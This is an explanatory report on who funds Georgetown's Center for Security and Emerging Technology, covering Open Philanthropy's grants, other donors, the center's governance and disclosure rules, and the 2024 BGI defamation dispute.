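# Who Funds Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

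## Open Philanthropy's grants, 2019 to 2021

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organization in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, in Washington, D.C. Its staff study how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies affect national and international security, and they write reports and give briefings for people in government. CSET opened in early 2019. By August 2021, it reported more than 50 full-time staff, more than 120 publications, and citations in reports by the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Congressional Research Service and several other think tanks. It also reported being cited by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, though CSET's founding director sat on that commission. By then, former staff had taken jobs at the National Security Council, in the White House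 science office and in Congress. CSET's director writes in its *Annual Report 2025* that the center soon became the world's largest research organization on AI policy.

Most of the money behind that growth came from Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that recommended four grants to CSET, totaling $105.25 million, between January 2019 and August 2021. Open Philanthropy's own funds came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, whose foundation is called Good Ventures. On November 18, 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, partly because it had begun to advise other donors as well. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving wrote that it had worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. It also reported that it had helped the couple give more than $4 billion and had directed more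 than $100 million from other donors in 2024.

Open Philanthropy's grant pages use the phrase "recommended a grant" rather than "made a grant" because the staff who investigate a grant are separate from the legal entity that pays it. Under the current process, described in Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator talks to the prospective grantee and writes up the case, and senior staff approve it conditionally. The organization then sends a formal recommendation to its own grantmaking entity or to an outside partner, such as Good Ventures or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which does the legal checks and makes the final decision. In practice, more than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone on to receive funding.

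Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, written before the change of name, lists both donors on the board of its nonprofit arm, Moskovitz as chair and Tuna as a member. Good Ventures had no full-time staff and relied on Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell for research. It also published the grants it funded on Open Philanthropy's advice in its own database, so adding the two databases together counts the CSET grants twice. Good Ventures' entry for August 2021, *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, has the same amount and nearly the same wording as Open Philanthropy's.

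### The founding grant

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET. Georgetown University announced the center the following month, describing it as the largest in the United States on AI and policy, and said it had beaten several other top-25 universities to host it. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organization of the U.S. intelligence agencies. He told the university that demand for AI policy analysis had grown much faster than supply, and that CSET would focus on AI before expanding to other topics.

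Luke Muehlhauser investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. His *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, published on February 28, 2019, the day of Georgetown's announcement, refers readers to the full grant page for details. That page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, is the fullest public account of why Open Philanthropy wanted CSET to exist. Muehlhauser reviewed the page but did not write it, and CSET staff also read it before publication, so it contains only what both organizations were willing to publish.

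Open Philanthropy expected AI research to do good on the whole, with some risk from accidents and deliberate misuse. It reasoned that if progress continued quickly, calls for government action would become more frequent, and large funding decisions or regulations could then affect the outcome for better or worse. Nobody could foresee the details of those decisions in 2019, but a funder could improve in advance the information and advice that would reach policymakers.

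Open Philanthropy had a more specific worry about people in national security, and here it adopted the thesis of *Technology Roulette*, a report that former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about the report. Danzig argued that security officials concentrate too much on staying technologically ahead of rivals, which is not the same as being safe. In his view, a lead in AI doesn't prevent accidents or address what he called emergent effects, which arise from a whole system and cannot be found in any one part of it. His example was how several countries' military preparations produced the First World War. Open Philanthropy had in mind arms races, and crises in which a country strikes first because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. It thought that a single-minded pursuit of superiority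 could make such dangers much worse, and it wanted officials to hear that from people they would take seriously.

Open Philanthropy had spoken on background with people in defense, intelligence and policymaking, and concluded that they respected Matheny. It also valued his outlook, believing that he was unusually alert to the risks of new technology and largely shared its wish to do the most good for the money spent. That wish is the central aim of effective altruism, a movement with close ties to Open Philanthropy. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy and plans, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Most of the rest of the founding team came from government or universities, including Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, who had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security.

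Open Philanthropy called the grant an excellent bet within its "hits-based" approach, in which a funder accepts that many grants will achieve little and expects a few large successes to make up for the rest. The grant was large by Open Philanthropy's standards at the time. Open Philanthropy said this was partly because a new center needs a long commitment, and noted that it still spent less each year on AI risk than on global health or scientific research.

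It also listed its reservations:

- Useful advice on emerging technology is hard to give, and people understood the risks and benefits of advanced AI poorly in 2019. The grant might simply have come too early.
- Heavy government involvement in AI, and regulation above all, might be premature and do harm. By drawing attention to AI as a security matter, CSET could bring that about. Open Philanthropy thought CSET shared its caution and would communicate carefully.
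- The case for the grant depended a good deal on Matheny. If Matheny left, Open Philanthropy would have to "reconsider our support for, and alignment with," CSET's future plans.
- Any new organization meets difficulties that nobody has planned for.

The worry about regulation was the most serious of these by Open Philanthropy's own method. Muehlhauser explained why in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published between the November 2020 election and Joe Biden's inauguration. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 per unit. If the chance of producing nothing is instead 40%, and there is a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000. The figures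 do not describe CSET, but the reasoning fits its case well, because advice that led to bad regulation would have left the world worse off than no grant, while advice that came too early would mostly have wasted money.

Muehlhauser admitted in the same essay that he did not know whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it by giving an advantage to countries with weaker safety standards. Open Philanthropy therefore funded research, training and better advice for governments, and Muehlhauser gave CSET as an example of the last. That choice makes sense for a funder in doubt, since it can pay for advice without first settling on a policy. But this approach depends heavily on the advisers' judgment, which may be why Matheny's outlook mattered so much in the original case.

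### The three grants of 2021

In January 2021, two years into the five-year founding grant, Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million in general support, which the center could spend on any of its work. The founding grant averaged $11 million a year, so the addition equaled about nine months of funding at that rate. Open Philanthropy wrote that the money was meant to add to its original support, particularly for work on AI and security. It gave no other reason and did not say how long the grant would last.

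In August 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended a large renewal of $38.92 million over three years, again for general support. That averages just under $13 million a year, about 18% above the yearly rate of the founding grant. Muehlhauser was again the investigator. The remaining grant came from Open Philanthropy's program on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, where Andrew Snyder-Beattie was the investigator. The program recommended $3.33 million over three years for a CSET project on the extent and risks of dual-use bioscience research, which could serve harmful as well as beneficial ends. The project was meant to give policymakers a better picture of what such research means for security.

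| Award | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Five years | Launch of CSET |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | Not stated | General support |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | Three years | General support |
| August 2021 | $3,330,000 | Three years | Project on dual-use bioscience research |
| **Total** | **$105,250,000** | | |

CSET announced the two August grants as one $42 million increase, which brought its total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. The EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* dates the announcement to August 25, 2021. The grants for general support and the bioscience project add up to $42.25 million, which accounts for the figure. With the earlier $63 million, Open Philanthropy's grants total $105.25 million, so they exceed $100 million without any other donor.

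The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives a different total for Open Philanthropy's support between 2019 and 2021, $97 million, and describes CSET in that period as almost entirely dependent on it. The founding grant and the $42 million add up to exactly $97 million, so the newspaper probably left out the $8 million from January 2021.

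Only the bioscience grant, about 3% of the total, paid for a single named project. In the August announcement Murdick, by then CSET's director, praised funding that let researchers choose the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. But both times it gave general support, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had CSET's work on security and AI particularly in mind. There was also a written agreement, in grant letters that stated CSET's mission. Tessa Baker, CSET's director of operations, told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that Open Philanthropy's trust in CSET to pursue that mission was fundamental to the larger grant.

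The four grants average about $15 million a year over the seven calendar years from 2019 to 2025, but how much CSET had to spend in any one year is harder to work out. Five-year funding from January 2019 would run out at the start of 2024, and three-year funding from August 2021 would run out in August 2024. CSET spoke of having funds through 2025, so either the later grants started after their award dates or the center planned to spread the money out.

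### Matheny's departure and the renewal

On March 8, 2021, between the January and August grants, CSET announced that its director, Matheny, was joining the Biden White House. The original case for funding CSET had rested partly on him. Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) listed his three new posts: coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council, deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, and deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Washington Examiner reported in April 2026 that Matheny had stayed in government until June 2022 and was now chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute.

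In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. About five months after he left, it recommended what was at that point its second-largest grant to CSET. Its January 2021 page names Matheny as CSET's leader. The August page, which is only a few sentences long, does not mention Matheny, the new director or the 2019 statement.

Open Philanthropy may well have reconsidered its support and been satisfied. Muehlhauser had handled the founding grant and knew what Open Philanthropy had said about Matheny. Murdick, who took over the center, had been on the founding team whose qualifications Open Philanthropy praised in 2019. By 2021 the center also had a record to judge. Under Coefficient Giving's present procedure, a renewal investigation concentrates on what the grantee has done since the last grant, and complex or multi-year commitments usually take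 four to six months. If Open Philanthropy worked in a similar way in 2021, it would have begun investigating the August grant at about the time Matheny left, or a little before. But it published no reasoning for the renewal comparable to its long 2019 page, so outsiders have to guess at its grounds.

Murdick told The Hoya that the first grant was "basically a risk" and that the new money was validation of the center's work and its effects on policy. This is a grantee's view of its own renewal, but it fits the goals Open Philanthropy set in 2019, which included preparing CSET's staff and affiliates for important roles in the policy community. By that measure, the founding director's move to the White House was a success for the grant, even though the director's departure was also one of its risks.

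### Awards after 2021

No award to CSET after August 2021 has turned up in the published grant records of Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. The founding grant's page, in a version with a 2025 copyright notice, offers slight supporting evidence. Its "Related Items" section links to the general support grants of January and August 2021 and to a grant for a different organization. A later general support grant to CSET would naturally have appeared there, but the list is incomplete, since it leaves out the bioscience project.

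This does not prove that the funding stopped. Coefficient Giving says in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* that its databases contain the vast majority of its grants. It makes rare exceptions where publicity could endanger a grantee or make the work much less effective, for instance in a sensitive political setting. It usually publishes an entry within a few months of a grant, but it sometimes waits for the grantee to announce it first, and it combines some similar grants in one entry. Searching has also become harder because each fund has had a separate database since the organization changed its name, and CSET's past grants came from two programs, AI and biosecurity. In mid-2025, Coefficient Giving also stopped writing a summary page for most grants.

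The *Funding Policy* on CSET's website still lists the funder under its old name, in a band for donors of $10 million or more. That band has no upper limit, so the listing would be the same whether the total were $105 million or $150 million.

If Coefficient Giving has stopped funding CSET, lack of money is an unlikely reason. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of funders on the EA Forum, puts its AI safety giving at about $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion in 2026. A grant at the yearly rate of the August 2021 renewal would have been about 3% of the 2025 figure. The period covered by the $100 million that CSET announced ended in 2025. Unless there is an unpublished award, the center now depends on what remains of the earlier grants and on its other donors: the Hewlett Foundation, other foundations, individuals and technology companies.

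## Hewlett, other foundations, individuals and technology companies

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a California grantmaker that ran a cybersecurity policy program for about a decade, is CSET's largest donor by published grants after Open Philanthropy. Its four grants add up to $5.575 million, about a twentieth of Open Philanthropy's total. For most other donors, CSET discloses only a range of amounts, and some of the ranges are wide.

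### Hewlett's grants

On November 11, 2019, Hewlett awarded $2 million over 24 months to start CyberAI, a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*. The project began in January 2020 under Ben Buchanan, who taught at Georgetown. The project's main questions, according to CSET's *Hewlett Foundation Grant to Support Cutting-Edge Research*, were how much automation could improve cyber defense, whether it would make accidental damage and escalation more likely, and what it meant for stability between nations.

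The Hewlett Foundation renewed the grant on March 14, 2022, with $3 million over 36 months. The renewal also covered AI's effect on disinformation campaigns, which CyberAI had published research on in May 2021. In its 2023 annual report, CSET wrote that this research gave policymakers an 18-month head start on the release of ChatGPT. CSET described the two CyberAI grants as $5 million over five years.

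Hewlett's later grants were much smaller and supported the center as a whole. The foundation awarded CSET $300,000 over 24 months on December 14, 2023, through its cybersecurity program, and added $275,000 over 12 months on October 26, 2024. While their terms overlapped, the two grants together provided $425,000 a year, less than half the average rate of the CyberAI grants.

Hewlett has since returned to the field with far more money. On July 16, 2026, the foundation announced that it aimed to give $100 million through 2031 for work on the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It had already announced $10 million in exploratory grants in February, and it planned another $10 million for the rest of 2026. The July announcement names two recipients of the February money, Stanford's Hoover Institution and Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security, and does not mention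 CSET. Vanderbilt said its share was $2.5 million over two years, for research on topics including AI-driven influence operations.

CSET would be a natural candidate for this money because it has teams working on cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI governance, all of which fit Hewlett's stated priorities. Eli Sugarman, who is leading the new initiative through its startup phase, previously directed Hewlett's cybersecurity program. But Hewlett named the two institutions only as examples, so the announcement does not show whether CSET has received any money.

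Hewlett has also supported public interest technology at universities through a network it convened with the Ford Foundation and New America, a Washington research organization. New America's *$3.1 Million Awarded to Grow Field of Public Interest Technology* describes this Public Interest Technology University Network as a partnership of 21 colleges and universities. In an August 2021 CSET announcement, Murdick credited the network as one of the center's supporters, alongside Open Philanthropy, Hewlett and Georgetown. The announcement gives no sum, and the network is missing from all of CSET's donor lists examined here.

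### Other foundations and individuals

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds uses of AI and data that serve the public, has made three known grants to CSET totaling $1.25 million. The first, for $250,000, supported CyberAI's research on cyber defense and on how people enter careers in AI and cybersecurity, which CSET said would include barriers to high school education in those subjects. The following year, CSET announced a $500,000 grant for CyberAI to develop diverse talent and study ways to counter disinformation. The third grant, also for $500,000, went to CSET's Foresight on Emerging Tech project and appears in the foundation's *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023). The foundation's lists of recipients for 2024 and 2025, published in *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024) and *As the World Races to Accelerate AI*, include neither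 CSET nor Georgetown.

The Rockefeller Foundation lists $250,000 for CSET from November 2023 to February 2025 in its entry titled *Georgetown University*. The money paid for research and meetings on how the federal government could use generative AI to improve people's well-being and address social and environmental problems.

Less is public about two larger donors. The NobleReach Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to bring technical talent into public service, had given CSET between $1 million and $6 million by the 2023 donor list. It supports PATHWISE, a project that maps where AI and cybersecurity workers train and where employers need them. ExecutiveBiz's *CSET, NobleReach Partner to Better Understand AI, Cyber Talent Demand & Supply* (2024) reported the partnership that January. In CSET's announcement, which doesn't include an amount, a NobleReach executive said the findings would help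 as the foundation began placing graduates in government technology jobs. Elon Musk's foundation was in the same range on the 2023 list, but CSET's lists don't show what its money was for.

The remaining foundations include the Diller–von Furstenberg Foundation ($500,000 to $999,999) and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation ($200,000 to $499,999). The smaller individual donors include Richard Danzig, whose *Technology Roulette* had influenced Open Philanthropy's case for founding CSET.

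### Four donor lists

Murdick wrote in the 2023 annual report that CSET would be "diversifying our funding and research" in 2024. The lists published since then include more donors but give less information about how much the largest one contributed.

| List | Gifts covered | Open Philanthropy's band | Number of other donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 annual report | Cumulative | $100,000,000 or more | 12 |
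| 2024 annual report | Cumulative | $10,000,000 or more | 19 |
| 2025 annual report | Made in 2025 only | Not listed | 13 |
| CSET website, late September 2026 | Cumulative | $10,000,000 or more | 29 |

In 2023, CSET's published donation bands showed that Open Philanthropy had given over $100 million and that no other donor had given more than $6 million. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lowered the top band's minimum to $10 million and raised the next band's maximum to just under $10 million.

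The lists also disagree in places. CSET listed Forterra, a company that makes self-driving systems for military vehicles, at $15,000 to $99,999 for 2025 alone. The later website list puts the company's cumulative total at $2,500 to $14,999, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, is listed by name for 2025 at $100,000 to $999,999 but is absent from the website list. That list includes Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit he co-founded, at $15,000 to $199,999. CSET may have combined the two, in which case Schmidt's own gift was less than $200,000.

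### Open Philanthropy's share

The 2023 list is the best basis for estimating how much of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, because its upper bands are the narrowest. Adding up the lowest and highest amounts that the other donors could have given produces these limits:

| Band in 2023 | Donors | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000–$6,000,000 | 3 | $3,000,000 | $18,000,000 |
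| $500,000–$999,999 | 2 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| $200,000–$499,999 | 4 | $800,000 | $2,000,000 |
| $15,000–$199,999 | 2 | $30,000 | $400,000 |
| $2,500–$14,999 | 1 | $2,500 | $15,000 |
| **All other donors** | **12** | **about $4.8 million** | **about $22.4 million** |

Open Philanthropy's four grants totaled $105.25 million. That is about 82% of the combined total if the other funders gave $22.4 million, or about 96% if they gave $4.8 million.

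The published grants narrow this range. By the end of 2023, Hewlett had awarded $5.3 million and Rockefeller $250,000. McGovern's first two grants totaled $750,000, which matches its band on the list. Using these sums instead of the bands gives a share of about 83% to 92%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the Musk and NobleReach foundations, which together could have given between $2 million and $12 million.

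The estimate assumes that the list is complete and that CSET had received everything it had been awarded. The list may be incomplete, since the university network is missing from it, but a modest grant would hardly change the result. Part of the August 2021 renewal may also still have been unpaid at the end of 2023. But CSET placed Open Philanthropy's funding above $100 million, and using exactly $100 million changes either end of the original range by less than one percentage point.

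Applying the same method to the September 2026 list, with the published sums for Hewlett, McGovern and Rockefeller, puts Open Philanthropy's share of CSET's lifetime funding at about 67% to 89%. This assumes that Open Philanthropy gave nothing after 2021. The low figure would also require four other donors to have given nearly $10 million each, so the share is probably well above two-thirds. CSET has many more donors than it had in 2023, but most of its funding since it was founded has come from Open Philanthropy.

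### Gifts made in 2025

The largest donors listed for 2025 are Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, at $1 million or more each. Schmidt, NobleReach, Hewlett and the Smith Richardson Foundation are listed at $100,000 to $999,999. Open Philanthropy is not listed under either its old name or its new one.

Open Philanthropy's absence from the list doesn't establish that its support has ended, because the list covers gifts made in a single year, and CSET could have spent that year drawing on earlier grants. It is also unclear whether CSET counts a gift when a donor promises it or when the money arrives. Hewlett is on the list, but its latest published grant to CSET dates from October 2024, so either Hewlett made another grant in 2025 or CSET counted a payment from an older one. If CSET counts payments, Open Philanthropy's absence would mean that it sent no money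 in 2025, but if CSET counts only new awards, installments of an older grant could still have arrived.

The 2025 gifts total at least $2.4 million. The August 2021 renewal alone averaged almost $13 million a year, so gifts near the $2.4 million minimum would have replaced less than a fifth of it. But the true 2025 total could be several times the minimum, because the top band has no upper limit and the later website list shows only that Falls and Google.org have each given less than $10 million.

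Staff numbers would help show whether CSET has had to cut back, but its annual reports for 2024 and 2025 give no count. It reported 63 full-time staff in 2023, up from more than 50 in August 2021. Its reported output went from more than 100 reports, blog posts and commentaries in 2023 to "over 80 pieces of analysis" in 2024. This is weak evidence of cutbacks, because CSET may have counted differently in the two years and a research center can publish less for many reasons besides money.

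Helen Toner, who became interim executive director in September 2025, wrote in the 2025 annual report that CSET had used the change of leadership to review its strategy. The center chose four priorities: the American and Chinese technology sectors, the use of AI in national security, data on scientific progress, and the security and governance of the most advanced AI. Toner thanked supporters and said CSET could not do the work without them, but did not discuss its budget.

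### Technology and defense companies

No technology company appeared on the 2023 list. By September 2026 CSET listed nine companies or parts of companies, including several whose products it studies. It also listed the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI.

| Donor | What it does | Cumulative band, September 2026 | First listed |
|---|---|---|---|
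| Google.org | Google's charitable arm | $1,000,000–$9,999,999 | 2025 |
| Frontier Model Forum AI Safety Fund | Pays for AI safety research | $200,000–$499,999 | 2024 |
| Google Research | Google's research division | $15,000–$199,999 | 2024 |
| Microsoft | Software, cloud computing and AI | $15,000–$199,999 | 2024 |
| Apple | Consumer electronics and software | $15,000–$199,999 | 2025 |
| Leidos | Defense and technology contracting | $15,000–$199,999 | 2025 |
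| Scale AI | Data and software for AI developers | $15,000–$199,999 | 2026 |
| Nvidia | AI chips | $2,500–$14,999 | 2025 |
| Forterra | Self-driving military vehicles | $2,500–$14,999 | 2025 |
| Domino Data Lab | Data science software | $2,500–$14,999 | 2024 |

Google.org has given at least $1 million. The other nine donors in the table have together given at most about $1.5 million, which is less than 2% of what Open Philanthropy gave. Nvidia has given less than $15,000. In 2025, however, Google.org was one of CSET's two largest donors.

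The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has supported CSET directly and also contributed $1 million in 2023 to the AI Safety Fund, another CSET donor. The foundation described the fund as a joint effort involving Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. Google is connected to the donor list in three ways, through its charitable arm, its research division and the fund.

CSET also raises money through the CSET Forum, a selective membership program for companies, foundations and individuals. It offers signature, gold and silver memberships, with a separate silver level for individuals. Signature members can request three private briefings, and gold members two. CSET also lists benefits such as roundtables with researchers, early access to reports, an annual luncheon and, at some levels, private dinners with the center's leaders.

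Most of CSET's foundation grants pay for research that anyone can read. Forum members pay partly for time with the researchers and an earlier look at their work, which the public does not get. CSET tells businesses that its research can inform their strategy, and says that the Forum will provide resources it needs to continue. It does not publish the membership fees. Members receive recognition on its website and in its annual report, but the donor lists do not identify them as members, so a reader cannot tell whether a listed company made a gift or bought a membership.

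## How Georgetown governs CSET, and the BGI dispute

Donors support CSET by giving money to Georgetown University. The Hewlett Foundation, for example, records its October 2024 grant as going to the university for the benefit of CSET, which makes Georgetown the party to the agreement. The center belongs to the School of Foreign Service, and its researchers are university employees. They look to Georgetown for a defense when someone threatens to sue over their work, as the Chinese genomics company BGI did in 2024.

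### CSET inside the university

Job advertisements are the most detailed public source on how the university handles CSET's money. CSET's advertisement for a *Business Operations and Management Specialist* describes a program that awarded up to six research grants a year to outside groups. CSET staff gathered the proposals and drafted the awards, but Georgetown's Office of Research Services reviewed and issued them. CSET worked with the same office to set up and renew its own grants, and the university's procurement staff made the final decisions on contracts.

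Georgetown University's undated job advertisement *Financial Operations Manager, Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes a manager who prepares CSET's annual budget and works with university finance offices to answer funders' questions. This work includes checking that each expense is reasonable, documented, allowed by the funder, and charged to the right project. The manager also checks "indirect cost recovery," the money a university takes from a grant for overhead such as buildings and administration. Georgetown therefore collects overhead on at least some of CSET's awards, though the advertisement gives no rate.

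These are controls on spending, and none of the duties listed gives the finance offices a say in what CSET publishes. The center itself is responsible for research. According to Georgetown University's *Director of Analysis, Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2024), the director oversees the research agenda and a team of 25 researchers. Cara LaPointe took the job in the fall of 2025.

Fundraising also starts inside CSET, but the center informs university leaders about it. CSET advertised for a *Director of Communications and Strategic Engagement* to run its individual and corporate giving programs and report to its executive director. The person hired would tell the school's dean, the provost, the research administration office and the university's fundraising office about donor outreach. The advertisement mentions no right for any of them to veto a donor.

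Less is public about how Georgetown chooses the center's director. CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025) announced that Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, would replace Dewey Murdick on September 2, 2025. Joel Hellman, the dean of the School of Foreign Service, praised her in the announcement as "instrumental in building CSET from the ground up." CSET did not say who chose her or why Murdick was leaving. Toner was still interim director when she testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026. Her staff page, CSET's *Helen Toner*, now lists her as executive director.

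### The funding policy

CSET accepts money from donors who share its interest in security and emerging technology and respect its intellectual independence. Under its policy, the research agenda comes from questions raised by policymakers and other leaders and from gaps that its own staff notice, not from donors. Yet some donors have paid for work on a particular subject. Open Philanthropy, for example, funded a bioscience project, and Rockefeller funded work on generative AI in government. Such grants can be consistent with the policy if staff choose a topic first and then look for someone to fund it, but CSET does not explain how project grants fit with the way it sets its agenda.

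The policy also requires staff to follow both Georgetown's rules on conflicts of interest and CSET's own procedure. The university's rules apply to all employees, with extra requirements for "investigators," whom Georgetown University's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines as people involved in externally sponsored research or education. Many CSET researchers probably qualify, since outside donors pay for the center's work.

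Under these rules, staff must disclose significant financial interests, whether their own or their relatives', that reasonably relate to their university duties. Georgetown University's *Compliance with University Financial Conflict of Interest (FCOI) and Intellectual Property (IP)* sets a threshold for investigators of $5,000 from an outside source over two years. Questions go to a conflict of interest officer or the university's lawyers. The university's *Financial Conflicts of Interest Policy* does not cover some related problems, including research misconduct and competing demands on an employee's time.

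CSET's own procedure is broader, because it covers relationships and obligations as well as money. It works as follows:

1. Employees tell their CSET managers about any outside obligation, relationship or material interest that may overlap with their work.
2. CSET records these disclosures in an internal register of interests.
3. It reviews them twice a year, and again whenever a new project begins.
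4. Where there is a real or apparent conflict, the employee's project lead and CSET's director of people and operations decide what to do. They can add a disclosure to a report, take the person off the project, or choose another remedy.

Nobody outside CSET has a stated role in the last step. The director of people and operations helps settle conflicts and also oversees the budget, as the supervisor of the financial operations manager.

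The larger gap is that this procedure covers the interests of individual employees but not those of the center. A researcher who consulted for Google would have to report it before writing about the company, but Google.org's gift to CSET would not need to go in the register because it is not a staff member's personal interest. CSET's published policy does not require a report about a company to mention that the company is a donor, and it has no rule on whether donors may comment on drafts, though CSET may have unwritten practices on both points. Readers can at least look up a company on the public donor list.

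### The advisory board

In October 2025, about a month after Toner took over, CSET launched an advisory board with six founding members. CSET gives their current and earlier positions:

| Member | Current position | Earlier experience |
|---|---|---|
| Lauren Bedula | Managing director, Beacon Global Strategies | Policy director at Business Executives for National Security |
| Michael Brown | Partner, Shield Capital | Director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit; chief executive of Symantec |
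| Alan Estevez | Senior adviser to the law firm Covington and other companies | Under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls |
| Michael J. Howard | Chief operating officer, Maryland State Retirement and Pension System | Securities and Exchange Commission; accounting |
| Joel Meyer | Head of federal civilian business, Anthropic | Deputy assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security |
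| Sarah Sewall | Executive vice president, IQT, which invests in technology for U.S. intelligence agencies | Senior posts at the State and Defense Departments |

CSET's page on the board consists of biographies. It includes no charter, term of office or list of duties, and no mention of any power to approve a budget, accept a donor or hold back a report. Judging by its name and the public record, the board can advise the center but has no formal power over it.

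Some advisory board members have a professional stake in subjects that CSET studies. Meyer works for Anthropic, a leading AI developer. CSET's cybersecurity team has analyzed Chinese hackers' use of Anthropic's tools, and Toner has spoken on television about the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic is not on CSET's donor list under its own name, but it helped finance the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which is listed. CSET's disclosure rules refer to employees, and the center has not said whether board members must also declare their interests.

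### What is not public

CSET publishes more about its donors than about its finances. Its funding policy and its 2025 annual report leave out several documents that would help an outsider judge who controls the center:

- The grant agreements. Funders publish sums and short descriptions, but not the full terms. The agreements would show what a donor can require in return for its money and when it can stop paying.
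- The budget. The closest thing to a published figure is in the advertisement for a financial operations manager, where Georgetown put it at $14 million a year from more than ten gifts and grants. That is close to the yearly average of Open Philanthropy's four grants.
- The register of interests. CSET describes it as internal, so readers learn of a conflict only if the center adds a note to a report.
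- Separate accounts. The annual report has no statement of income, spending or reserves.

An independent American think tank normally has to file a public tax return showing its income, spending and senior staff pay. CSET would not normally file its own because it is part of Georgetown. Being part of the university gives the center experienced finance offices and a legal department, but it also makes its finances harder for outsiders to follow.

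### The BGI dispute

On May 9, 2024, CSET published *China, Biotechnology and BGI*, a report on how the Chinese state supports its biotechnology companies. Anna Puglisi wrote it with Chryssa Rask. Puglisi had been the U.S. national counterintelligence officer for East Asia and then a senior fellow at CSET, but she had left CSET by the time the report came out. The report covered Shenzhen-based BGI and a related company, MGI, which says it is independent of BGI.

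Puglisi (2024), in *Testimony before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, summarized the findings that most shareholders of the two companies had direct or indirect ties to the Communist Party, that Chinese government funds had invested in both, and that the companies shared leaders with the state. She also argued that tariffs and export controls would probably do little to correct the imbalance, because an early-stage technology has few products to tax or restrict. She wanted American policy to address China's system as a whole rather than one company at a time.

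The companies had a lot at stake because Congress was considering the BIOSECURE Act, which National Review's *Ex-Georgetown Researcher Claims School Has Withheld Support amid Chinese Biotech Firm's Threats* described as an effective U.S. ban on BGI and other Chinese genomics firms. On June 17, 2024, BGI's lawyers sent Puglisi a letter accusing her of defamation. They asked her and CSET to retract the report, and asked her to say she had been wrong and to stop discussing the analysis. MGI's lawyers wrote in July to ask for changes.

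Puglisi made the letters public on September 19, 2024, when she testified before the House committee. She also criticized Georgetown, saying it had promised her support and then "refused to indemnify my defense." Indemnifying someone means promising to cover their legal costs and any damages they have to pay.

Such a promise can matter even when a claim is weak. *How the CCP Uses the Law to Silence Critics* (2024), the transcript of the hearing held by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, includes the example of Scott Paul, who leads an American manufacturing group. The Chinese carmaker BYD sued Paul for saying that the Communist Party controlled it. According to Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, Paul spent years in court and lost his insurance policy because of the litigation. Jill Goldenziel of the National Defense University, who testified at the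 hearing, cautioned that many lawsuits by Chinese businesses may be ordinary litigation and that more research was needed to know whether the Chinese state was behind them.

Murdick, then CSET's executive director, answered Puglisi on LinkedIn after the hearing. He wrote that CSET and Georgetown "stand fully behind the report" and would defend it and its authors if the letters led to formal legal action. He said Puglisi knew this, had chosen to hire her own lawyer, and had declined the university's help. Georgetown's offer to have its lawyers represent her in any litigation over her work there remained open, and Murdick called any suggestion otherwise false.

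These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Georgetown could offer its own lawyers and still refuse to pay for one Puglisi chose. As National Review pointed out, a university's interests can differ from its employee's, which is a good reason to want separate counsel. A university might prefer to settle a case by withdrawing a report, while the author wanted to fight. Murdick's promise applied only if the companies took formal legal action, but Puglisi needed a lawyer before that, to deal with the letters. In the quoted parts of the post, he did not say whether Georgetown would pay damages if she lost. The main open question is what the university had promised her earlier, and neither side has published anything that answers it.

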